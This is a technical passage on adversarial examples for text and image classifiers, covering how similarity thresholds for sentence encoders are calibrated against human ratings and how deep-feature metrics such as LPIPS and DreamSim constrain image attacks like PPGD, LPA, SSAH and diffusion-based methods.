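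Existing attacks fell well short of this. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of the genetic attack by Alzantot's group averaged 2.70.

Jin and colleagues had obtained a much better result for TextFooler with a different question. Their judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average for short film reviews was 0.91. In the later study, TextFooler's examples from the same dataset averaged 3.37 out of 5, which is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies attacked different models and used different judges, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Sentence encoders have the same flaw, so asking people about similarity, as Mechanical Turk's ready-made form for this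 kind of task does, is a poor way to check the encoders.

The calibration itself had four steps:

1. Show people pairs of words and ask whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Comparing the answers with the cosine of the counter-fitted vectors led to a word threshold of 0.9.
2. Keep the word threshold at 0.9 and run the attack with sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.
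3. Collect ten ratings for each of 100 examples at every threshold, 5,000 ratings in all.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the average rating is about 4. This gave a sentence threshold of 0.98.

At six cents per rating, step 3 costs about $300, so a similar study is affordable for most research groups.

Step 2 generates new examples at each threshold, which is better than filtering a single batch because the search tries other candidates when the constraint rejects one. The examples it finds at 0.98 therefore include some that it did not find at 0.95.

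The sentence threshold of 0.98 depends on the word threshold, because the word swaps in every example in the second study had already passed a word threshold of 0.9. With a looser word threshold, the same sentence threshold might have produced a lower average rating.

The average rating can also reach 4 when many examples are bad. If 80% of the examples averaged 4.5 and the other 20% averaged 2.3, the overall mean would be 4.06, even though a fifth of the examples had probably changed their meaning. The judges often disagreed, too. At the 0.98 threshold, an average of 5.6 of the ten judges chose the most common of the five answers. Reporting the share of examples whose own average reaches 4 would show the false passes more clearly.

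### Which encoder the 0.98 belongs to

The published accounts of the 0.98 threshold differ on which encoder was used. In the supplement to the *Reevaluating* paper, Morris and colleagues describe a BERT sentence encoder fine-tuned on entailment data and then on the STS Benchmark. BERT also appears in the caption of the graph of the ratings. But in the description of their code repository, they attribute the 0.98 threshold to USE.

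The supplement is more convincing because it describes the encoder's training in detail and is consistent with the graph. The repository also contains the recipe for the adjusted attack, and anyone reproducing the results should check which encoder it loads.

The same cosine can be a strict limit for one encoder and a lenient one for another, as Tacheny's comparison showed. The 0.98 figure comes from one encoder and one attack, so a different encoder needs its own calibration.

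### What stricter thresholds did to TextFooler

Morris and colleagues added the two new thresholds and a grammar checker to TextFooler, kept its search procedure, and called the result TFAdjusted. They compared the two attacks against BERT classifiers on five datasets and collected human ratings for three of them.

| Dataset | Mean rating, TextFooler | Mean rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
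|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

MultiNLI is an entailment dataset like SNLI, but its texts come from more varied sources. Ratings rose on all three review datasets, although the Yelp rating was still slightly below 4. The attack success rate dropped by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset.

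TFAdjusted's examples were also harder to recognise as altered. Judges shown a mix of original and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% of the time with TFAdjusted. Guessing would give 50%.

Changing the constraints had a far larger effect than changing the search. Morris and colleagues also ran the genetic attack's search under both sets of constraints, again on short film reviews. Under TextFooler's constraints, TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% of texts in this run and the genetic search on 95.0%. Under the strict constraints, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search did slightly better each time but used more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler had earlier appeared stronger because its constraints were looser, so a comparison of two attacks means little unless both use the same constraints.

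The number of candidate words also has to stay the same. In a test on news items, Zhan and colleagues increased it from 10 to 50 per step and changed nothing else, which raised the attack success rate by 19%.

### The word threshold and the sentence threshold

TFAdjusted changed several constraints at once, so the drop in success doesn't show how much the sentence threshold contributed. Morris and colleagues therefore removed the constraints one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

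| Constraint removed | Yelp | IMDB | Short film reviews | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9 | 45.0 | 28.7 | 44.4 | 31.2 |
| Word similarity | 74.6 | 87.1 | 52.9 | 82.7 | 69.8 |
| Grammar check | 5.8 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 9.0 |

Removing the sentence threshold raised the success rate by 18 to 31 points, and removing the word threshold raised it by 42 to 73 points. The word threshold was therefore the main reason the attack failed so often. The grammar check made little difference.

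On IMDB, the attack without a word threshold succeeded on 87.1% of reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold was still 0.98. It may have done better because the original required a minimum similarity for word swaps. But the result also shows that a strict sentence threshold can do little to restrict an attack on long texts.

This is a problem for attacks that check only whole sentences. Zhan and colleagues list the constraints of eleven word-level attacks. Four of the attacks, including BAE and TextBugger, have a sentence threshold but no word threshold, and only TextFooler has both. Adding the 0.98 sentence threshold to BAE would not make it as strict as TFAdjusted, because BAE would still lack a word threshold.

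The ablation measures only how many examples each constraint prevents. Morris and colleagues don't report human ratings for the versions with a constraint removed, so the word threshold may have rejected more harmful changes than the sentence threshold, more harmless ones, or both. Human ratings of 100 examples from each version would show which happened.

### The harmless changes that a strict threshold loses

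Raising τ to reject more changes of meaning also rejects harmless changes, because some harmless changes score lower than some changes of meaning. In one film review from the *Reevaluating* paper, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which turns criticism into something closer to praise. TFAdjusted found no successful change for this review, which is a clear improvement. In another review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and the change fooled the classifier, but TFAdjusted failed on this review too, probably because one of its constraints wrongly rejected a harmless change.

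The calibration study can't show how common such cases are, because the judges saw only examples that had passed the constraint. According to the repository's description, 0.98 preserves meaning without being too restrictive, but testing this would require labels for rejected changes as well.

The strict thresholds probably removed many genuine adversarial examples along with the bad ones. In a rough comparison that counts only examples that kept their meaning, TextFooler with USE succeeded on 41.5% of the short film reviews tested by Herel and colleagues, while TFAdjusted succeeded on 10.6% of texts from the same collection. False rejections can't explain the whole gap, because the target models were different and Herel's annotators applied a more lenient standard.

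Morris and colleagues conclude from the low success rate that language models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. This holds only for the changes that TFAdjusted can still make, which are small. In one example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turns the prediction from negative to positive. A classifier that withstands such edits may still fail on a good paraphrase that the constraint excludes.

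How to balance the two errors depends on the purpose of the attack. Zhan and colleagues recommend stricter constraints for examples that people must not notice, and looser ones for robustness tests and training data, which need many examples. The looser constraints make sense if people check the examples afterwards. Otherwise, false passes inflate the success rate and add wrongly labelled texts to the training data.

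There is limited evidence on whether more strictly checked adversarial examples are better for training. From 9,595 short film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set separately to the training data and trained BERT five times per set. The TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the TFAdjusted examples raised it a little. Neither set significantly changed the model's robustness. Because the TextFooler set was about nine times as large, the experiment can't separate the effect of better examples from the effect of having fewer. It does suggest that adding many loosely checked examples has little value for training.

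### Whether one threshold can serve every text

A single τ is unlikely to suit texts of very different lengths, since changing one word moves the embedding of a long text less than that of a short one. In the simple model of unrelated word vectors, a threshold of 0.98 allows four replacements in a 215-word review and none in a 20-word review. The ablation on film reviews is consistent with this, as the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the long reviews and 52.9% of the short ones when only the sentence threshold and the grammar check were in place.

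Factors other than length also affect the attack's success rate. In the same test, it succeeded on 69.8% of SNLI's sentences, even though they average eight words. The ratings don't follow length exactly either. TFAdjusted's examples scored lower on Yelp, where texts average 152 words, than on IMDB, where they average 215.

Another reason to treat very short texts separately is that Jin and colleagues found USE similarity to be more stable above about ten words. They therefore analysed the entailment datasets separately from the longer classification texts, even though they were only examining how similarity related to the share of words changed.

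The threshold also depends on the task, because the task determines which edits change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails the hypothesis that a kid is running. If an attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct answer changes from entailment to neutral, since the kid may be a boy. The same swap in a film review would rarely affect whether the review is positive. A threshold that works for sentiment could therefore be too loose for entailment, even with the same encoder and sentences of the same length.

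One practical solution is to divide texts into a few length bands and calibrate τ separately for each band and task. Encoding a fixed window around each change reduces the differences between bands, but then the calibration has to use the same window. The calibration and the attack must also use the same comparison text, so a threshold calibrated on similarity to the original doesn't apply to an attack that compares each candidate with the previous version.

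### Choosing τ from labelled pairs

Measuring both kinds of error requires labelled pairs that include changes a strict threshold would reject. Suppose an attack without a similarity constraint produces 200 altered texts, and people judge that 120 kept their meaning and 80 did not. The encoder gives each pair a similarity score. Counting the pairs that score above each of four thresholds might give the following invented results.

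| τ | Harmless changes accepted (of 120) | Changes of meaning accepted (of 80) | False passes among accepted pairs | Harmless changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 118 | 62 | 34% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 106 | 34 | 24% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 82 | 12 | 13% | 32% |
| 0.98 | 45 | 3 | 6% | 63% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false rejection. If they are equally bad, 0.90 is best, with 34 false passes and 14 false rejections, or 48 errors in total. If a false pass is three times as bad, 0.95 has the lowest weighted total, at 3 × 12 + 38 = 74. If it is five times as bad, 0.98 has the lowest, at 5 × 3 + 75 = 90. Setting this weight before looking at the attack results prevents anyone from choosing the threshold that makes a model look strong or weak.

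A limit on the share of false passes is easier to explain to readers. If at most 10% of the accepted examples may have changed meaning, 0.98 is the only threshold in the table that qualifies. But it accepted only 48 pairs, three of them false passes, so the 95% confidence interval for the share is wide, from about 1% to 17%. Labelling more pairs with scores near the likely threshold narrows the interval.

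If even the strictest threshold accepts too many changes of meaning, or rejects nearly all harmless changes, the encoder can't separate the two well enough for any τ to work. The remaining options are a better encoder or an additional constraint, such as TFAdjusted's word threshold.

The labelled pairs came from a search without the similarity constraint, so the chosen τ needs a second test. Running the full attack at that threshold and labelling a fresh sample of its successes shows how often the attack changes a text's meaning and still passes the similarity test. If people find no change of meaning in 30 randomly chosen successes, the true share of successes with changed meaning is probably below 10%, with 95% confidence. If they find some, the reported success rate needs correcting. For example, if an attack succeeds on 20% of texts and a quarter of the labelled successes changed meaning,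 the estimated rate of genuine successes is 15%.

Repeating the attack at several thresholds shows how much a result depends on τ. Zhan and colleagues tested USE and BERTScore at six minimum similarities from 0.5 to 0.95, with two runs of 500 texts for each setting. One of their quality measures was similarity under the larger version of USE, which isn't independent of a USE constraint. Such a study therefore still needs human labels at two or three of the thresholds.

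## Constraining image changes with deep features

A text attack can only accept or reject a candidate word. Pixels can change by tiny amounts and image encoders are usually differentiable, so an attack on images can compute how the similarity changes with each pixel and use this to guide the search.

There are three common ways to constrain image changes with deep features. As before, J(x′) measures how wrong the target's output is, and S(x, x′) is the similarity.

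- **Penalty:** maximise J(x′) + λ·S(x, x′) with a fixed λ.
- **Lagrangian term:** maximise J(x′) − λ·max(0, τ − S(x, x′)), which charges only for a similarity below τ, and raise λ until the shortfall disappears.
- **Projection:** take a step that increases J, then move the image back until its similarity is at least τ.

The Lagrangian method can produce an image whose similarity is slightly below τ, and projection is usually approximate, so both methods need a final check that rejects any image below the threshold.

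### The gradient of the cosine

All three methods need the gradient of the similarity. The original embedding u is fixed, so the cosine depends only on v, the embedding of the changed image. Differentiating û · v / ‖v‖ gives

∇ᵥ cos(u, v) = û/‖v‖ − (û · v) v/‖v‖³ = (û − cos(u, v) · v̂) / ‖v‖.

The chain rule then carries this gradient back through the encoder to the pixels.

The gradient is perpendicular to v, so following it changes the embedding's direction but does not bring its length closer to the original's. The gradient's magnitude is sin θ/‖v‖, where θ is the angle between the embeddings. At the original image, v equals u, so the cosine is 1 and the gradient is (û − û)/‖u‖ = 0. The gradient is zero there for every differentiable encoder, because the cosine is at its maximum.

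A similarity penalty therefore has no effect on the first step away from the original, however large λ is. Its gradient grows only as the embedding turns away from the original's. For embeddings of length 1, the size of the cosine's gradient is 0.20 at a cosine of 0.98 and 0.44 at a cosine of 0.9.

A fixed λ can't replace a threshold. If J rises by k for every radian the embedding turns, the penalised objective has a slope of k − λ sin θ, and the search stops where sin θ = k/λ. Stopping at a cosine of 0.9 requires a λ of about 2.3k. If λ is smaller than k, the penalty never stops the search. Since k varies from image to image, the same λ leaves some images almost unchanged and lets others change a lot.

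Projection uses the gradient differently. If an image has similarity S < τ and the gradient of S with respect to its pixels is ∇S, the shortest change that restores the threshold is approximately

δ = (τ − S) ∇S / ‖∇S‖².

The formula treats S as linear near the current image, so the attack has to apply it repeatedly. The formula also fails where the gradient is close to zero.

### LPIPS compares images position by position

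The best-known perceptual metric based on deep features is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it from the inner layers of convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network produces a grid, with a list of numbers (one per channel) at every position. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts the list at the same position in the other image, multiplies each channel by a weight, and squares the length of the result. It averages over positions and adds up the layers:

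d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_lp − ŷ′_lp)‖².

Here l is a layer, p is one of its N_l positions, ŷ and ŷ′ are the scaled lists for the two images, w_l holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

If all the weights are 1, each squared distance is 2 − 2cos, as for any two unit vectors. The formula becomes

d(x, x′) = 2 Σ_l (1 − c_l),

where c_l is the average cosine over the positions of layer l. Zhang and colleagues call this case equivalent to cosine distance. It is twice the cosine distance, averaged over positions and summed over layers, and it generally differs from the cosine between two whole-image embeddings. With unequal weights the link to cosine is only approximate.

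Averaging over positions makes local changes count for little, just as one changed word counts for little in a long text. If a change turns the features at 2 of 100 positions by a right angle and leaves the rest alone, that layer adds only 0.04 to the distance, even if those two positions contain the number on a speed-limit sign.

To test the metric, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements of 64-by-64-pixel image patches. In the main test, people saw a patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. Unweighted features from three classifiers matched the judgements 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for straight-line pixel distance. Because people often disagreed with each other, a person would have matched them only 73.9% of the time.

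Learning the channel weights from these judgements raised agreement on the outputs of real image-processing algorithms by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. It also bases the channels' scale on human perception, whereas a classifier's training may leave that scale partly arbitrary. Retraining the whole network on the judgements worked better on the kinds of distortion it had trained on but worse on the real algorithms.

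### DreamSim compares whole images

LPIPS works on local patches, so it has trouble with differences in pose, layout or the number of objects. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) addressed this with a metric closer to the sentence-level check for text. It turns each image into one embedding and computes the distance 1 − cos(u, v), so the usual requirement that similarity be at least τ means a distance of at most 1 − τ.

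DreamSim's embedding joins the outputs of three large vision models. Two of them, CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, learned to match images with captions, and the third, DINO, learned from images without labels. Fu and colleagues collected 20,019 sets of images produced by Stable Diffusion, each with a reference and two variants. At least six people judged each set, and all of them agreed on which variant was closer to the reference. The researchers fine-tuned the combined models on about 80% of the sets and held back the rest for validation and testing. DreamSim chose the same variant as people in 96.16% of the test sets, compared with 90.8% for the three models joined without fine-tuning.

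This figure can't be compared with the 69% for LPIPS features, because the two tests differ in difficulty. Fu and colleagues removed every set on which people disagreed, while the patch data kept the disagreements. DINO and OpenCLIP both did better than LPIPS on the new test.

The DreamSim test has two limitations as a basis for a similarity constraint. It checks only which of two variants is closer, so a metric could pass even if the same cosine doesn't always mean the same degree of similarity, and τ still needs calibrating. All three images in a set also came from a prompt naming the same category, such as "An image of a" followed by the name of an animal or object, so the test seldom checks whether a metric detects a change in the correct label. Fine-tuning on these data reduced agreement with human judgements in THINGS, a dataset about which categories of object are alike.

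### What different features keep fixed

A constraint on early layers mostly preserves local detail. *Task2Sim* (2021) compared ResNet-50 networks trained on different image collections. Their early features were largely alike, which suggests that these features represent edges, curves and textures. The differences appeared in later stages. Early layers should therefore give similar constraints whatever the training data. These constraints can also reject harmless changes, such as a small shift of the whole picture, because the edges no longer line up.

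Late layers depend more on the task the network was trained on. A classifier trained to name dog breeds needs features that separate a husky from a malamute, but it doesn't need features that show whether the dog stands on grass or snow. A constraint on its late features may therefore keep the breed fixed while letting the background change.

CLIP's embeddings reflect what a caption would describe. When Fu and colleagues searched photo collections for each metric's nearest neighbours, OpenCLIP tended to return images of the same class, while LPIPS tended to return images with similar low-level features, such as background colour. A CLIP constraint is therefore a reasonable way to preserve a picture's subject, though it only weakly preserves exact colours.

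Self-supervised models learn from images alone, and the training task affects what information their features retain. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that DINO's features represent object parts and separate an object's structure from its appearance. Similarity choices based on DINO's features differed from people's on about 10% of the DreamSim test. On small image patches, older self-supervised networks, including one trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, matched people's choices about as well as classifiers did.

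Colour explained more of DreamSim's choices than those of DINO or OpenCLIP, and foreground objects had more influence on DreamSim than on LPIPS. DreamSim was least affected by mirroring the reference image. Mirroring is harmless for a photo of a cat, but it turns a left-turn sign into a right-turn sign, so a constraint that hardly responds to mirroring could accept a change that alters the correct label.

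The right features therefore depend on what determines the label. For example, testing a classifier that sorts ripe from unripe tomatoes requires features that respond to colour, and testing a traffic sign classifier requires features that respond to small symbols.

Classification accuracy is a poor guide to choosing which deep features to compare. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that LPIPS can agree less with human judgments of similarity when its features come from a more accurate classifier. The paper proposes a metric that needs no deep features from a trained network. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) found that the choice of features strongly affects agreement with human quality ratings and that adding more features doesn't always improve it, so using every layer isn't a safe default.

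### Two attacks bounded by LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the usual limit on pixel distance with a limit on LPIPS. They write φ(x) for all the scaled features of an image in one long list and require

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ε.

This distance is the square root of LPIPS with all weights set to 1, so a bound of 0.5 on the distance corresponds to 0.25 on unweighted LPIPS. Applying the 0.5 bound directly to unweighted LPIPS would double the allowed LPIPS value.

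Their first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), alternates between a step and a projection. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, and let A be the matrix that describes how φ responds to small pixel changes. PPGD looks for the change δ that increases J the most while moving the features by at most η. To a first approximation, it maximises g · δ subject to ‖Aδ‖ ≤ η, and the solution points in the direction

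(AᵀA)⁻¹ g.

Suppose an image has two pixels that raise J equally, but changing the first moves the features ten times as far as changing the second. Then A has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, g is (1, 1), and the direction is (0.01, 1). PPGD changes the second pixel 100 times as much as the first, whereas an ordinary gradient step would change both equally. The attack concentrates on changes that barely move the features, whether or not people would notice them.

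For a real image, AᵀA is too large to invert. Laidlaw and colleagues instead approximate the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors.

If a step goes past the bound, a projection brings the image back. One version, Newton's method, repeats the straight-line correction described above, using distance instead of cosine, and usually needs two or three rounds. The other searches the line between the original and altered images for a point on the bound. The appendix inconsistently describes each as the method used throughout the paper. The main results match Newton's method more closely, so it is the better choice for reproducing them.

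The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

J(x′) − λ·max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ − ε).

LPA runs gradient steps with a penalty on feature distance, weighted by λ, which starts at 0.01. If the resulting image is outside the bound, the attack multiplies λ by ten and runs again, trying up to five values of λ in total. If the final image is still outside, LPA projects it back within the bound.

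Both attacks start from a slightly noisy copy of the original. One benefit is that this avoids starting at the original, where the distance has no well-defined gradient because of the square root.

### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both attacks, and five others, on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

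In the table, "noticed" is the share of answers that called the original and the altered image different. "Success" is the attack success rate against a classifier trained to resist this kind of attack. The attacks computed LPIPS from five layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The second column converts the bound into the average cosine per layer, assuming every layer contributes equally.

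| Bound ε | Average cosine | PPGD noticed | PPGD success | LPA noticed | LPA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.994 | 7% | 47.9% | 14% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 9% | 68.6% | 27% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 91.8% | 45% | 100% |

Under the same bound of ε = 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. LPA may use more of the distance the bound allows, or it may find changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's examples at this bound as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with people noticing 27% of them.

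They also report a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS distance and how often people noticed a change. Each point in this correlation is the average for one attack at one setting, so the result supports using LPIPS to compare how visible attacks typically are. It is much weaker evidence that a particular image below the bound looks unchanged.

The study also did not measure whether the correct label still applied. People can notice a slight colour change in a photo of a dog and still call it a dog, so the share of changes they noticed can't be read as a rate of false passes. A robustness test would need a second question about what the image shows.

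The LPIPS-bounded attacks succeeded more often than attacks that limit pixel distance when their changes were similarly visible. An attack with an ℓ2 limit succeeded 59.0% of the time, and people noticed 12% of its changes. LPA at its smallest bound succeeded 76.5% of the time, and people noticed 14%. But Laidlaw and colleagues ran each attack against a classifier trained to resist that type of attack, so the difference also reflects how well each kind of training worked.

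### Which network measures the distance

Laidlaw and colleagues tried the attacks with features from AlexNet, which is separate from the target network, and with features from the target itself, which they call self-bounded. The choice greatly affected how robust the same ResNet-50 classifier appeared. With Newton's method for the projection, its accuracy under LPA was 2.4% with AlexNet features and 53.8% with its own.

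The bound was 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for the classifier because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. This makes the comparison approximate, but a gap of 51 points is probably too large to come from imperfectly matched bounds alone. The gap is consistent with a general problem that arises when the target and the constraint share an encoder, which is that bounding the features also limits how far the output can move. A robustness test should therefore take its features from a separate network.

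### Training against the LPIPS-bounded attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained classifiers with a faster version of LPA, a method they call Perceptual Adversarial Training. At each step, the attack searches for the most damaging change within the LPIPS bound, and the classifier learns to label the altered image correctly. The fast version skips the final projection, so some training images exceed the bound, which would be unacceptable in a test.

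They tested the trained classifiers on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 image categories, against five attacks not used in training: two with limits on pixel distance, one that alters JPEG compression data, one that shifts pixels around, and one that changes colours. An image counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | All five other attacks | LPA |
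|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞-limited changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ2-limited changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, bounded by AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The figures are accuracies. Perceptual training at least doubled accuracy against the five attacks, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 to 17 points compared with ordinary training. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by noting that the five attacks produce very different pixel distances but similar LPIPS distances, so one LPIPS bound covers all of them reasonably well.

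Self-bounded training did at least as well here as training with AlexNet, even though a self-bounded test is misleading. Training only needs a varied supply of difficult images, and the five outside attacks measure the result independently.

These results are from 2020 and cover ResNet-50 classifiers on small sets of categories. They help explain how to bound an attack using deep features, but provide little evidence about how robust current vision models are. By 2022, LPIPS was one of several alternatives to pixel distance, along with measures based on colour, edges and object structure.

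### Lowering feature similarity on purpose

An attack can also treat deep features as the thing to change. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, introduced SSAH, which takes the target classifier without its final layer and uses the rest as an encoder. It pushes the embedding of the altered image away from the original and towards the least similar other image in the same batch. If s is the cosine with the original and r is the cosine with that other image, SSAH minimises

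max(0, α·s − β·r), with α = max(0, s − 0.2) and β = max(0, 1.2 − r).

Each weight shrinks as its cosine approaches its goal, so a part that is nearly finished has less influence on the attack. For example, if r stays at 0.3, then β·r is 0.27, and the expression reaches zero when s falls to about 0.63. The expression then no longer drives the attack to move the embedding.

SSAH starts from the unaltered image, where the gradient of s is zero, so an attack that only tried to lower s would never change the image. The first step comes entirely from r, whose gradient is generally nonzero there.

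A similarity constraint that used the same encoder would work against the attack, as it would in the attack on CLIP's text encoder. At τ = 0.9, it would reject the image in the example long before s reached 0.63. SSAH therefore limits how visible the changes are by splitting the image into coarse and fine detail with a Haar wavelet and penalising changes to the coarse part. The coarse part is in effect the image with each block of two by two pixels replaced by its average.

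Brightening all four pixels of a block by 4 levels adds 16 to this penalty. Brightening two of them by 4 and darkening the other two by 4 adds nothing, because the average stays the same. The attack can therefore make its changes in fine patterns, which people find hard to see along edges and in busy textures. But the penalty doesn't limit how strong these patterns can be, so even a strong checkerboard of light and dark pixels would add nothing. A limit on the largest pixel change would prevent this. Luo and colleagues used one in their tests against defended classifiers and online services, but not as part of the basic method.

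The table compares SSAH with the version without the wavelet penalty and with C&W, an established attack that minimises pixel distance. The target is a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

| Attack | Success | ℓ2 pixel distance | Coarse change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| SSAH without the wavelet penalty | 98.56% | 2.34 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
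| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses another network's features to compare the set of altered images with the set of originals, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. It is better evidence than the coarse change, which is almost what SSAH minimises. Most of SSAH's advantage over C&W in FID was present without the wavelet penalty. FID can't identify single images that changed visibly, because it compares whole sets.

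SSAH uses neither a threshold nor a penalty to keep feature similarity high. A low cosine between the target model's features for the two images suggests that the attack worked, but it isn't evidence that the picture's meaning changed.

### Attacks that regenerate the image

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Most of these steps work on a compressed version of the image called a latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. An attack can run the steps backwards to find a noisy latent that reproduces a given photo, alter that latent, and generate the picture again. The result may differ from the photo in shape, texture or colour and still look natural, so pixel distance is a poor way to limit these changes.

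Small changes to the latent can also turn the picture into something else. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that earlier diffusion attacks often fail to preserve what the original image shows. They attribute this partly to optimising similarity and attack strength together, which lets the search give up similarity for a stronger attack.

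Their attack, APA, separates the two aims:

1. It fine-tunes a small set of added weights in the diffusion model on the one photo under attack, so that the model tends to reproduce that photo even when something disturbs the latent.
2. It then changes the latent to mislead a classifier that the attacker controls, in the hope that other classifiers will make the same mistake.

Jiang and colleagues present the first stage as maximising a similarity reward. They start with the similarity between the generated picture and the photo, compare latents instead to save computation, and then approximate the similarity by how well the model predicts noise added to the photo's latent. The resulting reward is the standard diffusion training loss with its sign reversed, and it does not include the cosine similarity between deep features of the original and altered images.

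APA's second stage optimizes only for the classifier's error. After each update, a projection keeps the starting latent within a fixed distance of its original value, which limits changes to the latent but not to the finished picture. After the projection, the attack also steers some of the later denoising steps towards a wrong label. A latent within the limit can therefore still produce a picture that has lost its meaning.

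Jiang and colleagues claim that APA misleads unseen classifiers more often than earlier attacks while keeping high visual consistency. Neither of its stages uses feature similarity, so anyone who wants a similarity constraint has to add it. The simplest way is to decode each finished picture, compare it with the original photo using an encoder that the attack didn't use, and reject it if the cosine is below a threshold calibrated on pictures from the same attack. The comparison should use the saved file, because rounding and compression change the pixels and can move a borderline picture across the threshold.

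## How image features can mislead the constraint

If an image encoder is over-sensitive, it gives very different embeddings to two images that look alike, so the constraint rejects harmless changes. The constraint can also accept changes of meaning, because an over-invariant encoder gives nearly the same embedding to two images that look different.

Over-sensitivity lowers the attack success rate, but the examples that pass the test are still valid. Over-invariance allows invalid examples to pass, and raising the threshold doesn't exclude them if their cosine with the original is almost 1. The same encoder can have both faults.

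### Why some changes cost nothing

For a small change δ to an image, the embedding moves from u to roughly u + Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the embedding responds to each pixel. Part of this movement runs along u and only changes the embedding's length, which the cosine ignores. Call the sideways part s. It turns the embedding by an angle of about ‖s‖/‖u‖, and since 1 − cos θ is roughly θ²/2 for a small angle,

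1 − cos(u, v) ≈ ‖s‖² / (2‖u‖²).

Suppose u has length 10. A change that moves the embedding sideways by 2 lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.98, while one that moves it by 2 along u leaves the cosine at 1. A change that moves the embedding sideways by 0.1 lowers the cosine by only 0.00005. If the approximation held for larger changes, a threshold of 0.9 would let an attack make this last change about 45 times as strong.

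Many small pixel changes have almost no effect on the cosine similarity. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. If the embedding has 512 coordinates, its direction can change in at most 511 independent ways. In a linear approximation, at least 150,017 independent directions of pixel change therefore leave the cosine similarity unchanged.

Most of these directions are probably harmless. A useful encoder has to ignore some differences, such as lighting, and many others are only faint noise. The constraint fails when an ignored direction changes what the picture shows. Attacks such as PPGD, which favour changes that barely move the features, will tend to find such directions.

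### Invisible changes that move the features

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured the over-sensitivity of similarity metrics using the image patches that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. Each set has a reference patch and two distorted versions of it, and Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 sets in which every judge had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. They then altered that version until the metric ranked it as the less similar one.

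One attack, projected gradient descent, could change every pixel by up to about 4 of 255 brightness levels. Another could change a single pixel in a 64-by-64 patch. The table shows how often each attack flipped a ranking that the metric and the judges had agreed on. SSIM is an older metric based on local image statistics, and DISTS compares deep features and is meant to tolerate small distortions.

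| Metric | Small changes to all pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line pixel distance | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

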